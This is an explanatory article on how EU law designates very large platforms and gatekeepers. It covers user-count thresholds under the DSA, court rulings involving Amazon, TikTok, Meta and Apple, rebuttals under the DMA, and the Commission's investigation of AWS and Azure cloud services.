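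Suppose 4% of users come across a dangerous product on a marketplace with 5 million users, and 1% do on a marketplace with 100 million. That is 200,000 people on the smaller marketplace and a million on the larger one. Each user of the larger marketplace is a quarter as likely to come across a dangerous product, but five times as many people do. Amazon's point would defeat the threshold only if the rate of exposure fell faster than the number of users rose, and Amazon produced no evidence for its related claim that dangerous products spread no faster on large platforms. But a user count is only half of the calculation, because it doesn't measure how often people come to harm.

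Amazon also noted that a platform can reach much of one country's population and still fall below the threshold. A service used by everyone in a country of 10 million would have less than a quarter of the users it needed. The court replied that such a platform was less likely to create risks for the EU as a whole. It added that Amazon had not explained why risks to democracy were purely national, given that the EU has its own democratic processes. That reply offers little reassurance to a country worried about its national election, though the DSA's general rules would still apply to the platform there.

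Amazon and a German trade association that supported it proposed two other tests. The EU could have used qualitative criteria based on each platform's actual effect on society and the economy, or it could have treated the user count as a presumption that a company may rebut, as the DMA does. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the DSA, but thought examining platforms case by case would create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon answered that only a few platforms were involved, so the extra work would have been small compared with the costs designation imposes on them. Neither Amazon nor the association disputed that the process would have taken longer, and the General Court treated that as sufficient.

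A simple threshold has the advantage of speed, at least when nobody doubts what kind of service is being designated. Amazon's designation came 67 days after its published statement, compared with more than ten months for ChatGPT.

EU lawmakers have wide discretion on complex social and economic questions, so the court asked only whether their choice of 45 million users as the threshold was "manifestly inappropriate". It did not decide that this number is the best measure of risk. Academics are still debating how much the judgment settled about the meaning of systemic risk. *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (Stanescu, 2026), for example, is a reply to a critic of Stanescu's own work.

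Amazon has appealed, as Tar reported in February 2026 in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission has appealed too, although it won. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) explains that the Commission objects to the court having let Amazon contest certain provisions of the DSA through a challenge to its designation. The Commission had argued in the General Court that Amazon's real target was the duties of listed platforms, and that a challenge to a designation was the wrong place to contest them. If the Commission's appeal succeeds, companies may find it harder to contest those duties by challenging their designation.

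### A counting method in the wrong document

The Commission also charges each designated service an annual fee for its supervision, in proportion to its average monthly users, so one provider's low figure raises the fees of the others. Suppose two services with 50 million users each have to share costs of €10 million. Leaving aside the law's other adjustments, each pays €5 million. If one reports only 25 million users, its share falls to €3.3 million and the other's rises to €6.7 million.

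When the Commission set the fees for 2023, it found that it could not reliably compare the providers' own figures. According to the General Court's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), providers had used different methods and data sources, their figures varied in precision, and some claimed that their information was confidential. The Commission instead used data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, to estimate every service's users by the same method. It attached a description of the method to each fee decision.

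TikTok asked the court to annul its fee, arguing that the Commission should have used the providers' own numbers and asked for more information where those were incomplete. The court rejected this argument. Nothing in the DSA forbids a common method, and sharing out a fee depends on how large each service is relative to the others. The Commission also had good reason to doubt that the providers' methods were consistent. The rules on fees list the provider's published figure, its answers to questions and "any other information" as alternatives, so the Commission did not have to prefer the published figure.

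TikTok won on a different point. The court held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, and that the DSA required the Commission to set it out in a delegated act. The Commission has to consult experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament and the Council can object before the act takes effect. The Commission had instead attached the method to individual decisions, which avoided that scrutiny.

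The Commission had argued that a detailed method in a delegated act would be counterproductive, because new ways of estimating users might force it to update the act every year. The court was not persuaded. Recital 77 allows the Commission to use delegated acts because markets and technology are expected to affect the count.

The legal journal eucrim reports that Meta brought a parallel case about the fees for Facebook and Instagram and won for the same reason on the same day, 10 September 2025. Meta and TikTok still had to pay, because the court kept the fee decisions in force while the Commission corrected the form of its method, for at most 12 months after the judgments became final. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) noted that Meta still expected to pay €11 million for 2024.

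If neither side appealed within the usual two months and ten days, the judgments became final around 20 November 2025, and the Commission had until about the same date in 2026 to replace the method and the decisions.

The judgment may also affect designation. The General Court said that the number of average monthly active recipients must have the same meaning throughout the DSA, whether the Commission is designating a service or charging it a fee. The Commission had argued that the two procedures were separate and that it could use different data for each. After this ruling, it would probably struggle to defend counting 60 million users for a service's fee and 40 million for its designation. A proper counting method for fees would therefore supply much of the common method that Zalando says is missing.

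### Figures below the threshold

The Commission had already disagreed with a provider's figure before any of these rulings. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, published a figure of 33 million monthly users in the EU for the site in the six months to July 2023. The Commission designated Pornhub that December, after determining for itself that the site had more than 45 million. If the Commission was right, Aylo's count had missed at least 12 million people, or more than a quarter of the site's users.

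Aylo rejected the Commission's calculation and went to the General Court in March 2024. Outsiders have little basis for judging who was right, because the Commission had not published its decision by November 2026. The two sides may have disagreed about how to handle duplicates. Many people visit a pornography site without signing in and then delete their browsing history, so a raw count of visitors will include some of them several times. A provider has to correct for this and can easily overcorrect.

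User figures below the 45 million threshold, such as those Pornhub and Zalando relied on, deserve the most checking because they favour the company reporting them. A figure above the threshold is an admission that will cost the company money, so the Commission can safely act on it without a hearing, as the DSA allows. Yet the Commission's public list covers only designated services. Figures below the threshold are scattered across the providers' own websites, where fewer people are likely to notice a doubtful one.

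A user count can be disputed even when the company has been honest. Zalando published both of its figures, so anyone could see that the lower one left out most of its visitors. The dispute was about what to count and about data that Zalando did not have, so an auditor who checked only Zalando's multiplication would have found no error.

Self-reported numbers are good enough to identify the largest services, but much less reliable for services closer to the threshold. Zalando's higher figure was 2.7 times its lower one. YouTube, which the Commission lists at 416.6 million users, would still be far above the threshold if its true figure were 2.7 times smaller, but the same error could put a service with 100 million users below it, at 37 million.

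Outside estimates can help with those services, much as researchers estimate a model's training compute when its developer doesn't disclose it. But they work best for a whole website or app. Sensor Tower and Similarweb would have struggled to tell which Zalando visitors had seen a partner's shoes, especially when Zalando and the partner shared a product page. WhatsApp can report a separate figure for Channels because Channels and private chats are in different parts of the app. So whether anyone can count the right users depends partly on how the company designed its product, often years before a regulator asked for the number.

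## How does a company become a gatekeeper, and how can it contest that?

Under the DSA, a platform with 45 million users goes on the list even if its provider argues, as Amazon did, that it poses no special risk. Under the DMA, by contrast, a company that reaches the thresholds is only presumed to be a gatekeeper and can try to rebut that presumption. ByteDance tried this for TikTok and failed, while Apple, Microsoft and Samsung have succeeded for some of their services.

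### Three conditions and their numbers

Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) defines a gatekeeper by three qualitative conditions. It also sets a numerical test for each condition and presumes that a company that passes the test meets the condition.

| Condition | The law presumes it when |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | Its EU turnover reached €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its market value averaged at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also provide the same core platform service in at least three member states |
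| It provides a core platform service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| Its position is entrenched and durable, or foreseeably will be soon | The service reached both user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

The financial test covers the whole corporate group, so a free app that earns nothing can pass if its owner's turnover or market value is high enough. EU lawmakers explain in the recitals why a company can meet the test with either one. High turnover shows that a company already earns a lot from its users, while a high market value suggests that it could soon do so. Both also show that it has the financial strength to do things like buy other firms.

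The three-year requirement delays the presumption for new products. A marketplace that first had 10,000 business users in 2024 could not trigger the presumption until the end of 2026, however many shoppers it had. TikTok launched in the EU in its current form in August 2018, and the Commission relied on its figures for 2020, 2021 and 2022.

The delay could matter for chatbots. In its April 2026 review, the European Commission said it would assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants, a type of core platform service under the DMA. An assistant that first passed both user thresholds in 2025 would not trigger the presumption until the end of 2027. The Commission could act sooner only by using its separate power to investigate companies that do not meet all the thresholds.

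The Commission can update how companies calculate these figures, but the recitals rule out using that power to change the thresholds. The DMA's threshold of 45 million users therefore stays fixed unless lawmakers amend the law, whereas the DSA's threshold changes with the EU's population.

### From notification to compliance

A company must track its own figures and notify the Commission within two months of meeting all the thresholds. A company that is already a gatekeeper must do the same when another of its services reaches the user numbers for three years running. The Commission then has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. A designated company has six months to comply.

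So a company should have to comply with the DMA within about ten months of meeting its thresholds, unless there is a longer investigation. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, and the Commission designated it 64 days later, on 5 September. Its duties for TikTok began in March 2024. ChatGPT's extra duties under the DSA begin more than fourteen months after OpenAI published a figure above that law's threshold. The DMA is faster once a company qualifies, but a company can take years to qualify.

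The 45 working days start only when the Commission has received complete information, so an incomplete notification can delay the decision. A company that doesn't notify at all risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover under Article 30. If it also fails to answer the Commission's request for information, the Commission can designate it using the information it has. Not notifying also makes it harder to contest designation, because a company is meant to present its objections with its notification.

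### What a company may argue

To rebut the presumption, a company must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, although it meets all the thresholds, it does not meet one of the three conditions because of the circumstances in which the service operates. The law allows this only "exceptionally". The implementing rules require the company to say which condition each argument concerns, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a legal commentary on ByteDance's appeal.

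The Commission can respond in three ways:

- It can reject the arguments within the 45 working days and designate the company, if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. It did this with ByteDance.
- It can accept them without further investigation and leave the service off the list, as it did with Samsung's web browser in 2023.
- It can open a market investigation, which gives it more time to examine the arguments.

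Recital 23 limits what the Commission should consider. Relevant factors include the company's absolute size, the number of member states where it is present, how far and for how many years its user numbers have exceeded the thresholds, and the importance of the service given the overall scale of its activities. A company that had only just passed the thresholds would benefit more from these factors than one with several times the required number of users.

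The recital excludes two kinds of economic argument common in competition cases. The first is about market definition, such as a social network's claim that it competes with television and games for people's attention, which would make its market share look small. The second is about efficiency, such as a claim that combining two services makes both cheaper. Economists can spend months on such questions, so allowing these arguments would make the 45-day deadline hard to meet. The arguments are also partly irrelevant, because the DMA can apply to companies that are not dominant under competition law.

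ByteDance complained that the Commission had read this recital too narrowly and dismissed its "qualitative" evidence, meaning arguments not expressed in figures. It said that allowing only numbers to rebut numerical thresholds would be circular. In court, the Commission agreed that other evidence was admissible if it related directly to the thresholds, and that the recital's list only gave examples. It denied having rejected ByteDance's evidence for being qualitative. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the General Court added that the two kinds of evidence may be impossible to separate. For example, the claim that people open a browser only by accident is qualitative, but a company would probably support it with figures on how long they stay.

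The court still set a high standard of proof. A company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. Raising some doubt isn't enough, and the company has to supply the evidence.

### Why TikTok's arguments failed

ByteDance told the Commission that TikTok was a video-sharing platform and had not met the user thresholds in each of the last three years. The Commission classified it as a social network and found that it had met them in each year. In court ByteDance no longer disputed either finding, so the case depended on whether it could rebut the presumption that it was a gatekeeper. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost 2.8 times the threshold.

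ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, and it passed the financial test only because its worldwide market value exceeded €75 billion. Its first argument was that this value came mainly from its business in China and did not show how much TikTok could earn in Europe. The Commission called this irrelevant because the legal test uses the value of the whole company.

The court thought the Commission had gone too far. Wolters Kluwer explains that a company may, in principle, use its low EU turnover to show that its global value overstates its potential to earn money from EU users. But ByteDance would have needed evidence that it could not use its wealth to strengthen its position in the EU, for example because of cultural or regulatory barriers, and it provided none. This requirement seems reasonable, since profits made in China can pay for advertising or engineers in Europe. It also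 means that the argument will rarely work, because few companies can prove that such barriers stop them from using their wealth in the EU.

Second, ByteDance argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because many of its users also used Facebook and Instagram ("multi-homing"), so businesses could reach them elsewhere. ByteDance added that it had no ecosystem, meaning a family of connected services that makes it harder for users to leave.

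The court replied that using several social networks is common. It also thought TikTok's users were bound to overlap heavily with Facebook's and Instagram's, because those networks were already popular when TikTok arrived. Arithmetic supports the court here, because the smaller of two services always shares a higher percentage of its users with the other. TikTok had about half as many EU users as Facebook. If TikTok has 125 million users, a rival has 250 million and 100 million people use both, then 80% of TikTok's users also use the rival, but only 40% of the rival's users also use TikTok. If a high percentage were enough to avoid designation, a service could avoid it largely because a bigger one existed.

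The overlap is also a poor measure of how much a business needs TikTok. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* (2024) notes that young users spent more time on TikTok than on other social networks. A company selling clothes to teenagers may need TikTok even if all of them also have Instagram accounts they seldom open.

The third argument was that TikTok was a challenger without an entrenched position. Meta and Alphabet had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts, which grew quickly. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but said it had since consolidated its position. It had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram in a few years, despite the copies. That is good evidence of strength, but it doesn't necessarily show that the strength will last, because a service that gained on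 established rivals so quickly might lose its position just as quickly.

ByteDance also complained about the procedure. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July 2023, and ByteDance replied a week later. In its final decision, the Commission treated ByteDance as having an ecosystem, which it had not told the company beforehand. The court acknowledged this but held that the Commission's other reasons were sufficient.

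The General Court agreed to an expedited procedure and ruled eight months after ByteDance sued. It had refused ByteDance's request for interim measures in February 2024.

### The appeal

ByteDance took the case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. The Grand Chamber, a large panel of judges for important cases, heard it on 12 May 2026. It was the first gatekeeper case to reach the court, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026).

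Much of the hearing concerned how strong a company's evidence must be at the notification stage. ByteDance argued that the law contains two tests. A company must prove that its situation is exceptional to escape designation altogether, but to get a market investigation, it need only present relevant arguments backed by some evidence, even if inconclusive. It could then develop its case during the investigation. ByteDance argued that the General Court had wrongly merged the two tests and so required too much evidence too early.

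The Commission replied that there is a single standard. It also claimed discretion over whether to open an investigation, because the law uses the word "may". That discretion lets it clear a service immediately when the company's case is particularly strong. ByteDance answered that "may" describes the Commission's options, and that the Commission must investigate once a company's arguments meet the standard.

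On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the court to rule against ByteDance. He said people's use of other social networks does not "in itself" show that TikTok is not an important gateway, The Straits Times reported. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases. They should rule within months.

Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard. This standard is stricter than ByteDance wanted, but it doesn't require the near-certainty that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" might suggest.

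Schrepel also points out that the court asked Biondi about only some of ByteDance's arguments. Biondi's opinion covers the first and third parts of the first ground of appeal. The second part, according to the notice of appeal on EUR-Lex, is about whether ByteDance meets the condition on internal market impact, to which its low EU turnover is relevant. The General Court had already found a mistake in the Commission's reasoning on that condition, so Biondi's recommendation is a less complete guide to the result than the headlines suggest.

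Even if ByteDance wins, companies may not find it much easier to escape designation. Wolters Kluwer reports that the judges asked whether the two tests would produce different results, and it doubts that they would. The main difference would be that more companies could get a market investigation.

### The rebuttals that worked

Every service in this table had met the numerical thresholds. The times run from notification to decision.

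| Service | What the company disputed | Commission's response | Time or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | All three conditions | Rejected; service listed | 64 days |
| Samsung Internet Browser | That it was an important gateway | Accepted | First stage, in 2023 |
| iMessage | That it was an important gateway | Accepted | After a market investigation |
| Bing, Edge and Microsoft's advertising service | That they were important gateways | Accepted | After a market investigation |
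| Apple Ads and Apple Maps | That they were important gateways | Accepted | 70 days |

Apple notified the Commission about Apple Ads and Apple Maps on 27 November 2025 and submitted its rebuttal at the same time, according to the European Commission. The Commission concluded on 5 February 2026 that neither was an important gateway. Allowing for the Christmas holidays, this was within the 45 working days, and the Commission appears not to have needed a market investigation.

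Apple and Microsoft remained gatekeepers because of their other services, so their successful rebuttals had a limited effect. Apple still has to follow the DMA's rules for the App Store and iOS, and its rebuttals spared it extra duties only for iMessage, Apple Maps and Apple Ads.

The services that escaped designation also all have a larger rival already on the list. Bing competes with Google Search, Edge and Samsung's browser with Chrome, Apple Maps with Google Maps, and iMessage with WhatsApp. TikTok had larger rivals too, but it had grown to half the size of Facebook and was designated. This suggests that the Commission considers a service's size relative to the leaders in its category, as well as whether it has passed 45 million users.

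Such comparisons make sense, since a gateway's importance is hard to judge without considering the alternatives. The General Court also compared TikTok with Facebook and Instagram. But comparing services comes close to defining a market, which the recital excludes. Whether Apple Ads looks small depends on whether it is compared with all online advertising or only with advertising for apps. The law keeps formal arguments about market definition out of the rebuttal, but it can't remove the issue completely.

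### Too easy to escape, or too hard?

A critic could say that the DMA makes it too easy for large companies to avoid designation. Every service in the table has at least 45 million users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and all but one stayed off the list. Wolters Kluwer notes that every company that got a market investigation kept the service in question off the list. A small business that gets many of its customers through Apple Maps may depend on it even though Google Maps is bigger.

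However, the Commission can reject weak arguments at the first stage, so the cases that reach an investigation should be the strongest. Companies' perfect success rate therefore doesn't show that the investigations are too lenient. The commentary instead concludes that the Commission designates a company whenever it has already made up its mind and investigates only when it hasn't. There have been too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

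The DMA is also supposed to help other firms challenge the leaders, which is a good reason to spare some runners-up. If it imposed the same duties on Bing as on Google Search, complying might take up a larger share of Bing's resources and leave Google in a stronger position. ByteDance made much the same argument about TikTok and Meta.

ByteDance's lawyers argued that the presumption had become too rigid and that a law meant for entrenched companies was also catching fast-growing challengers, according to Courthouse News. The Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth was a reason to apply the law, which is meant to act before a platform becomes untouchable. ByteDance also said that TikTok had only 8–12% of the market. The General Court had already found the evidence for this inadmissible, and any such figure depends on how the market is defined.

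The commentary's broader criticism concerns the General Court's statement that none of ByteDance's arguments, alone or together, was substantiated enough to cast doubt on the presumption. The commentary takes this to mean that ByteDance would have lost even if it had been right that it lacked an ecosystem, that its users were free to leave and that it operated at a smaller scale. If so, it is hard to imagine a company of that size rebutting the presumption. But this reading goes slightly too far, because the court was judging the evidence ByteDance had submitted, and better evidence for the same claims might have led to a different result.

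The complaint about procedure is more convincing. A company has to put its whole case into the notification without knowing which points the Commission will dispute, and it can't introduce in court any argument or evidence it left out. ByteDance said the final decision contained five new facts, taken from online articles and blogs, which it had not had a chance to answer. It had met the Commission four times before notifying and once more after replying to the preliminary views, so it had some idea of the Commission's concerns. But those meetings are of limited help if the Commission changes its reasons afterwards.

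Giving companies a second chance to submit evidence would be fairer but slower. If every company with a plausible argument received a market investigation, the 45-day deadline would lose much of its value. Services growing as fast as TikTok did need quick decisions most, but their position is also the hardest to judge from past figures. A short extra round letting companies answer only the new points might solve most of the problem without adding much time.

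Many respondents to the European Commission's consultation wanted the DMA revised, mainly to deal with new problems in digital markets. In its review, the Commission concluded that the law did not need amending for now and that its procedures had proved "fit for purpose".

### Going to court over a listing, or the lack of one

Companies can also contest how the Commission draws the boundaries of a service. Apple has separate App Stores for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple TV and Apple Watch. The Commission treated all five as one core platform service, and Apple sued. If the stores counted as separate services, each would have to reach the user thresholds on its own. The iPhone's store would easily do so, but a store for televisions or watches might not.

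The General Court sided with the Commission because all the stores serve the same purpose of connecting app developers with users, Xinhua reported. A gatekeeper therefore can't make a service count as smaller by offering a separate version for each device.

Apple also asked the court to overturn the Commission's classification of iMessage as a messaging service covered by the DMA, even though the Commission had decided not to designate iMessage. The court refused to consider this claim. Reuters' *Apple loses challenge against EU's rules over App Store, iPhone rules* explains that the classification had no binding effect on Apple by itself, because none of the DMA's obligations applied to iMessage. A company that wins its rebuttal therefore can't challenge the parts of the Commission's reasoning it dislikes.

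Meta lost its case over Messenger in June 2026 but won on Marketplace, according to News Ghana. In October The Straits Times described Meta as still challenging both listings.

Opera, by contrast, wants the court to annul the Commission's decision not to list Microsoft's Edge, a competing browser. The EU's Official Journal published notice of the case, T-357/24, in September 2024, and the Commission still counted it as pending in May 2026. Under the EU treaties, anyone challenging a decision addressed to someone else normally has to show that it concerns them directly and individually. A competing browser maker is more likely to succeed at this than an ordinary Edge user.

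If Opera wins, the court will annul the decision but will not designate Edge itself. The Commission will have to assess Edge again, and might designate it or clear it a second time with better reasons. Meanwhile, Edge has had no gatekeeper duties of its own. Windows is on the list, though, and in 2025 Microsoft made it easier for Windows users to choose another default browser.

Opera could sue over the omission because the DMA's procedure had produced a decision to challenge. Microsoft had notified the Commission that Edge met the thresholds, and the Commission then had to decide whether to accept Microsoft's objections. If Microsoft had counted fewer than 45 million users and sent no notification, there would have been no decision, and Opera would first have had to persuade the Commission that Microsoft's count was wrong.

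## How can the law reach a firm that falls below the numbers?

The Commission can list a company that falls below the DMA's user thresholds through qualitative designation, which means investigating the company's actual position. It has already listed Apple's iPadOS this way. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet, are the two largest cloud computing services in the EU, but neither reaches the thresholds. In early December 2026, the Commission was close to a decision on both.

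### What the Commission has to show

Under Article 3(8) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, the Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper even if it misses one or more of the numerical thresholds. ByteDance met the thresholds, so it was presumed to be a gatekeeper and had to rebut that presumption. No presumption applies to a company below the thresholds, so the Commission has to show that the company has a significant impact on the market, provides an important gateway between businesses and users, and holds an entrenched position.

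It can draw on seven kinds of evidence:

- the company's size and position, including its turnover and market value
- the number of business users and end users
- network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join, and advantages from data
- economies of scale and scope, including those from business outside the EU
- lock-in, meaning anything that makes it costly or awkward for users to leave
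- a corporate structure that lets one part of the group subsidise another or share data with it
- other structural features of the business or service.

The Commission uses whichever of these are relevant, and the law gives them no weights or minimum values. It must also consider foreseeable developments, such as a planned merger. Qualitative designation is therefore flexible but hard to predict. Although a company can check its own user count, it can't calculate whether its customers are locked in enough to make it a gatekeeper. A company that doesn't meet all the thresholds also has no duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission has to identify candidates itself.

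iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, was a fairly easy case. It had fewer than 45 million monthly end users in the EU, but it had many times the required 10,000 business users, who for an operating system are software developers. The Commission expected the number of end users to grow and found that both groups were locked in. Other Apple products made it less attractive for iPad owners to switch, and developers could hardly ignore so many paying customers. iPadOS had therefore nearly met the test it failed and had easily passed the other user test. Cloud computing is harder, because the DMA's way of counting users doesn't fit the service.

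### The steps and the lighter rules

The Commission opens an investigation with a formal decision explaining what it is investigating and why. Article 17 sets targets of six months for sending the company preliminary findings and twelve months for finishing, which the Commission only has to "endeavour" to meet. The target is five months for investigating a company that has passed the thresholds but raised serious doubts about the presumption.

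After the Commission issues its preliminary findings, the company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. A committee of national representatives then gives a non-binding opinion on the draft decision. If the company seriously and persistently fails to comply with the investigation, the Commission can designate it based on the facts available.

A designated company normally gets the full set of duties. Article 17(4) allows a lighter set for a company that doesn't yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will. The Commission can then choose one or more duties from a short list, which includes the duty to let users take their data elsewhere but not the duty to ask users before combining their personal data across services. It may impose only the duties needed to stop the company from entrenching itself by unfair means.

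The lighter rules could suit a service growing as fast as TikTok once did, because they let the Commission act early without treating a challenger like an established gatekeeper. But the Commission would have to predict that the service will become entrenched, and a company could reasonably object that fast growth also shows how easily users switch services.

### Why AWS and Azure missed the thresholds

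The Commission opened investigations of AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, although neither met the thresholds for "size, user number and market position" (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets*, 2025).

The reference to size is puzzling, because the DMA's financial test covers the whole corporate group, and Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services. AWS alone had worldwide sales of $128.7 billion in 2025, according to *路透社：亚马逊 / 微软最赚钱的云业务在欧洲恐将列入“守门人”，面临最严监管* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Their cloud services seem to fall short on user numbers, which matter for two tests because the test for an entrenched position uses the same numbers.

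*Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (Manganelli, 2026), a study for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, explains why the shortfall is so large. The DMA's annex counts someone as an end user of a cloud service if they engage with the provider's services at least once in the month "in return for any type of remuneration". Manganelli reads this as requiring a direct commercial relationship with the provider. A company that runs its payroll app on AWS has such a relationship, but the employees who check their payslips in the app don't.

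Suppose 1,000 companies each host an app on the same cloud service, and each app has 100,000 users, with no overlap. An outage could affect 100 million people. Yet on Manganelli's reading, none of them counts as an end user of the cloud service merely for using one of the apps. Hosting more such apps wouldn't help the service reach 45 million end users, however much the economy came to depend on it.

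The count of business users could fall because a provider has become more powerful. For cloud computing, it covers companies that provide their own cloud services on the provider's infrastructure. Manganelli points out that a provider that drove these companies out of business would have fewer business users, and so be less likely to meet the threshold.

Ordinary competition law doesn't easily reach a firm that falls below the numbers. It deals mainly with abuse by a dominant company, and Manganelli argues that no single cloud provider is dominant in the legal sense. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together receive about 70% of the revenue from basic cloud infrastructure. Authorities in several countries have found practices that make it hard to leave a provider, including high fees for moving data out and large discounts for customers who commit to future spending.

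### Are they gateways?

On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it provisionally considered their cloud services important gateways, despite the missed thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their high turnover, their large and established user bases, and the cost of switching to another provider. The Commission also thought that the two companies had invested far more than their competitors and had led the market for many years.

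The Commission also said that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider. AI increases demand for computing, and AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the new demand within their own services.

These findings are good evidence of market power, but Manganelli argues that power alone doesn't make a firm a gateway. A gateway stands between two groups, as an app store does between developers and phone owners. A cloud provider supplies computing to a business, which then serves its own customers. On this view, lock-in and size can show that an existing gateway is important, but not that a supplier is one. An electricity company may be indispensable to an online shop without being the shop's route to its customers.

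The best reply is that the DMA lists cloud computing as a core platform service. Lawmakers must have expected that some cloud provider could be a gateway, and the listing would have little purpose if hosting other companies' services never counted. The DMA also defines a business user as someone who uses a core platform service in the course of providing goods or services to end users. A company that runs its app on Azure fits that definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether Azure is the company's gateway to those end users.

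Manganelli suggests two ways to close the gap. The first relies on the online marketplaces that AWS and Azure run, where the provider clearly connects two groups: software companies and the cloud customers they sell to. The same is true of Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, through which customers can use AI models from different developers.

Evidence about AWS Marketplace might justify listing only the marketplace, and not the computing that most customers pay for. The DMA's annex treats services from different categories as separate, even when a company offers them as one package, and a marketplace may belong in the category for online intermediation. Manganelli responds that the parts belong together because the same company hosts the software, sells it and offers competing products.

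His second suggestion is to consider everyone who is drawn into a provider's ecosystem through the services that run on it. This fits the economic reality better because it would include the employees who use the payroll app. But it also departs further from the annex, which under the DMA is relevant to qualitative assessments too. If Amazon or Microsoft goes to court, the designation would probably be weakest on this point, because the Commission can't rely on a presumption.

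### What the companies say

AWS argues that the EU already regulates cloud services through the Data Act, which makes it easier to change providers, and that further rules could deter investment in Europe. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) lists DMA duties that partly overlap with the Data Act, such as letting customers move their data. But the DMA also stops gatekeepers from favouring their own products. AWS's objection mainly gives reason to doubt that more rules are needed. It doesn't show that AWS isn't a gateway, and the DMA doesn't list overlap with other rules among the factors for designation.

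Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud. CNA cites estimates that AWS had 28% of the global cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%. That makes Google Cloud half the size of AWS and two-thirds the size of Azure. TikTok was also about half the size of its largest rivals when the Commission designated it.

The complaint has some force, since new duties for two of the three largest providers could help the third. But it supports investigating Google Cloud and gives no reason to leave out Azure. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, has asked for such an investigation. Its paper *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* argues that Google Cloud strengthens Google's position in other markets, including AI, search and video streaming.

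Disputes like this are hard to avoid without a numerical trigger. The DMA requires the Commission to designate a company that meets the three conditions ("shall"), but only allows it to open the investigation that would establish this ("may"), so it can choose whom to examine first. With a user threshold, Microsoft could have compared Google's figure with its own.

### A late decision

In October 2026 Stan relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to designate both services in November, though the date could slip. The Commission had still not designated them when IT之家 reported on the plan on 4 December.

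| Step | Target | AWS and Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opens | None | 18 November 2025 |
| Preliminary findings | 18 May 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
| Final decision | 18 November 2026 | Still to come on 4 December 2026 |
| Full compliance | Six months after designation | June 2027 at the earliest |

The delays are small, but even an investigation that finishes on time takes a year. The companies had much more time to respond than ByteDance, which replied to the Commission's preliminary views within a week. More than five months passed between the preliminary findings and early December.

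The Commission may also designate a cloud provider before it has the rules that best fit cloud services. In November 2025 it opened a third investigation, into whether the DMA's existing duties can deal with unfair practices in the cloud sector. Article 19 allows 18 months for such an investigation, so the findings should come by 18 May 2027. The Commission can then adapt some duties through a delegated act.

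CNA's sources said that AWS and Azure would have to meet new conditions as well as the existing ones, but gave no details. The Open Markets Institute wants targeted changes to the duties so that they cover cloud practices fully. Without such changes, some of the practices that led to the investigation could continue even after AWS and Azure were listed.

### Splitting a service to stay small

AWS and Azure fall below the thresholds because of how the DMA counts their users. Another company might try to get below them by splitting a large service into smaller ones. Article 13 prohibits doing this to avoid the thresholds, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means. The Commission can demand information when it suspects a split, and if a company has split a service anyway, the Commission can still designate it under the ordinary procedure.

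It is hard to prove why a company divided its service under this rule, because a company can have good commercial reasons to give a feature its own app. The annex avoids some of these disputes by setting out what counts as one service, whatever the company's motives. A company can't treat versions of a marketplace as separate mainly because they have different web addresses or serve different countries. If a marketplace has 20 million users on each of its German, French and Italian sites, and nobody uses more than one, it has 60 million users.

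The annex does require companies, however, to count services separately when people use them for different purposes. Apple argued that its App Stores for different devices were separate services, but the General Court disagreed. A company with a messaging app and a video app would have a much better case, even if the same people used both. Purpose becomes harder to define as products combine more functions, so a chatbot that also searches the web and buys train tickets could count as one service or three.

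### A missing category

The Commission can designate a firm on qualitative grounds even if it misses a numerical threshold, but the firm's service must still belong to one of the ten categories in Article 2 of the DMA. These are online intermediation (which includes marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video sharing, messaging, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and advertising. Generative AI has no category of its own. In its April 2026 review of the DMA, the Commission didn't propose one, but said that some AI services might qualify as virtual assistants.

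The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, based on those, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". Written questions count, so a text chatbot can qualify. A chatbot that only writes poems would probably fall outside the definition, because it doesn't give access to other services. One that orders groceries through another company's app fits well. Chatbots are moving closer to the definition as their developers connect them to other services.

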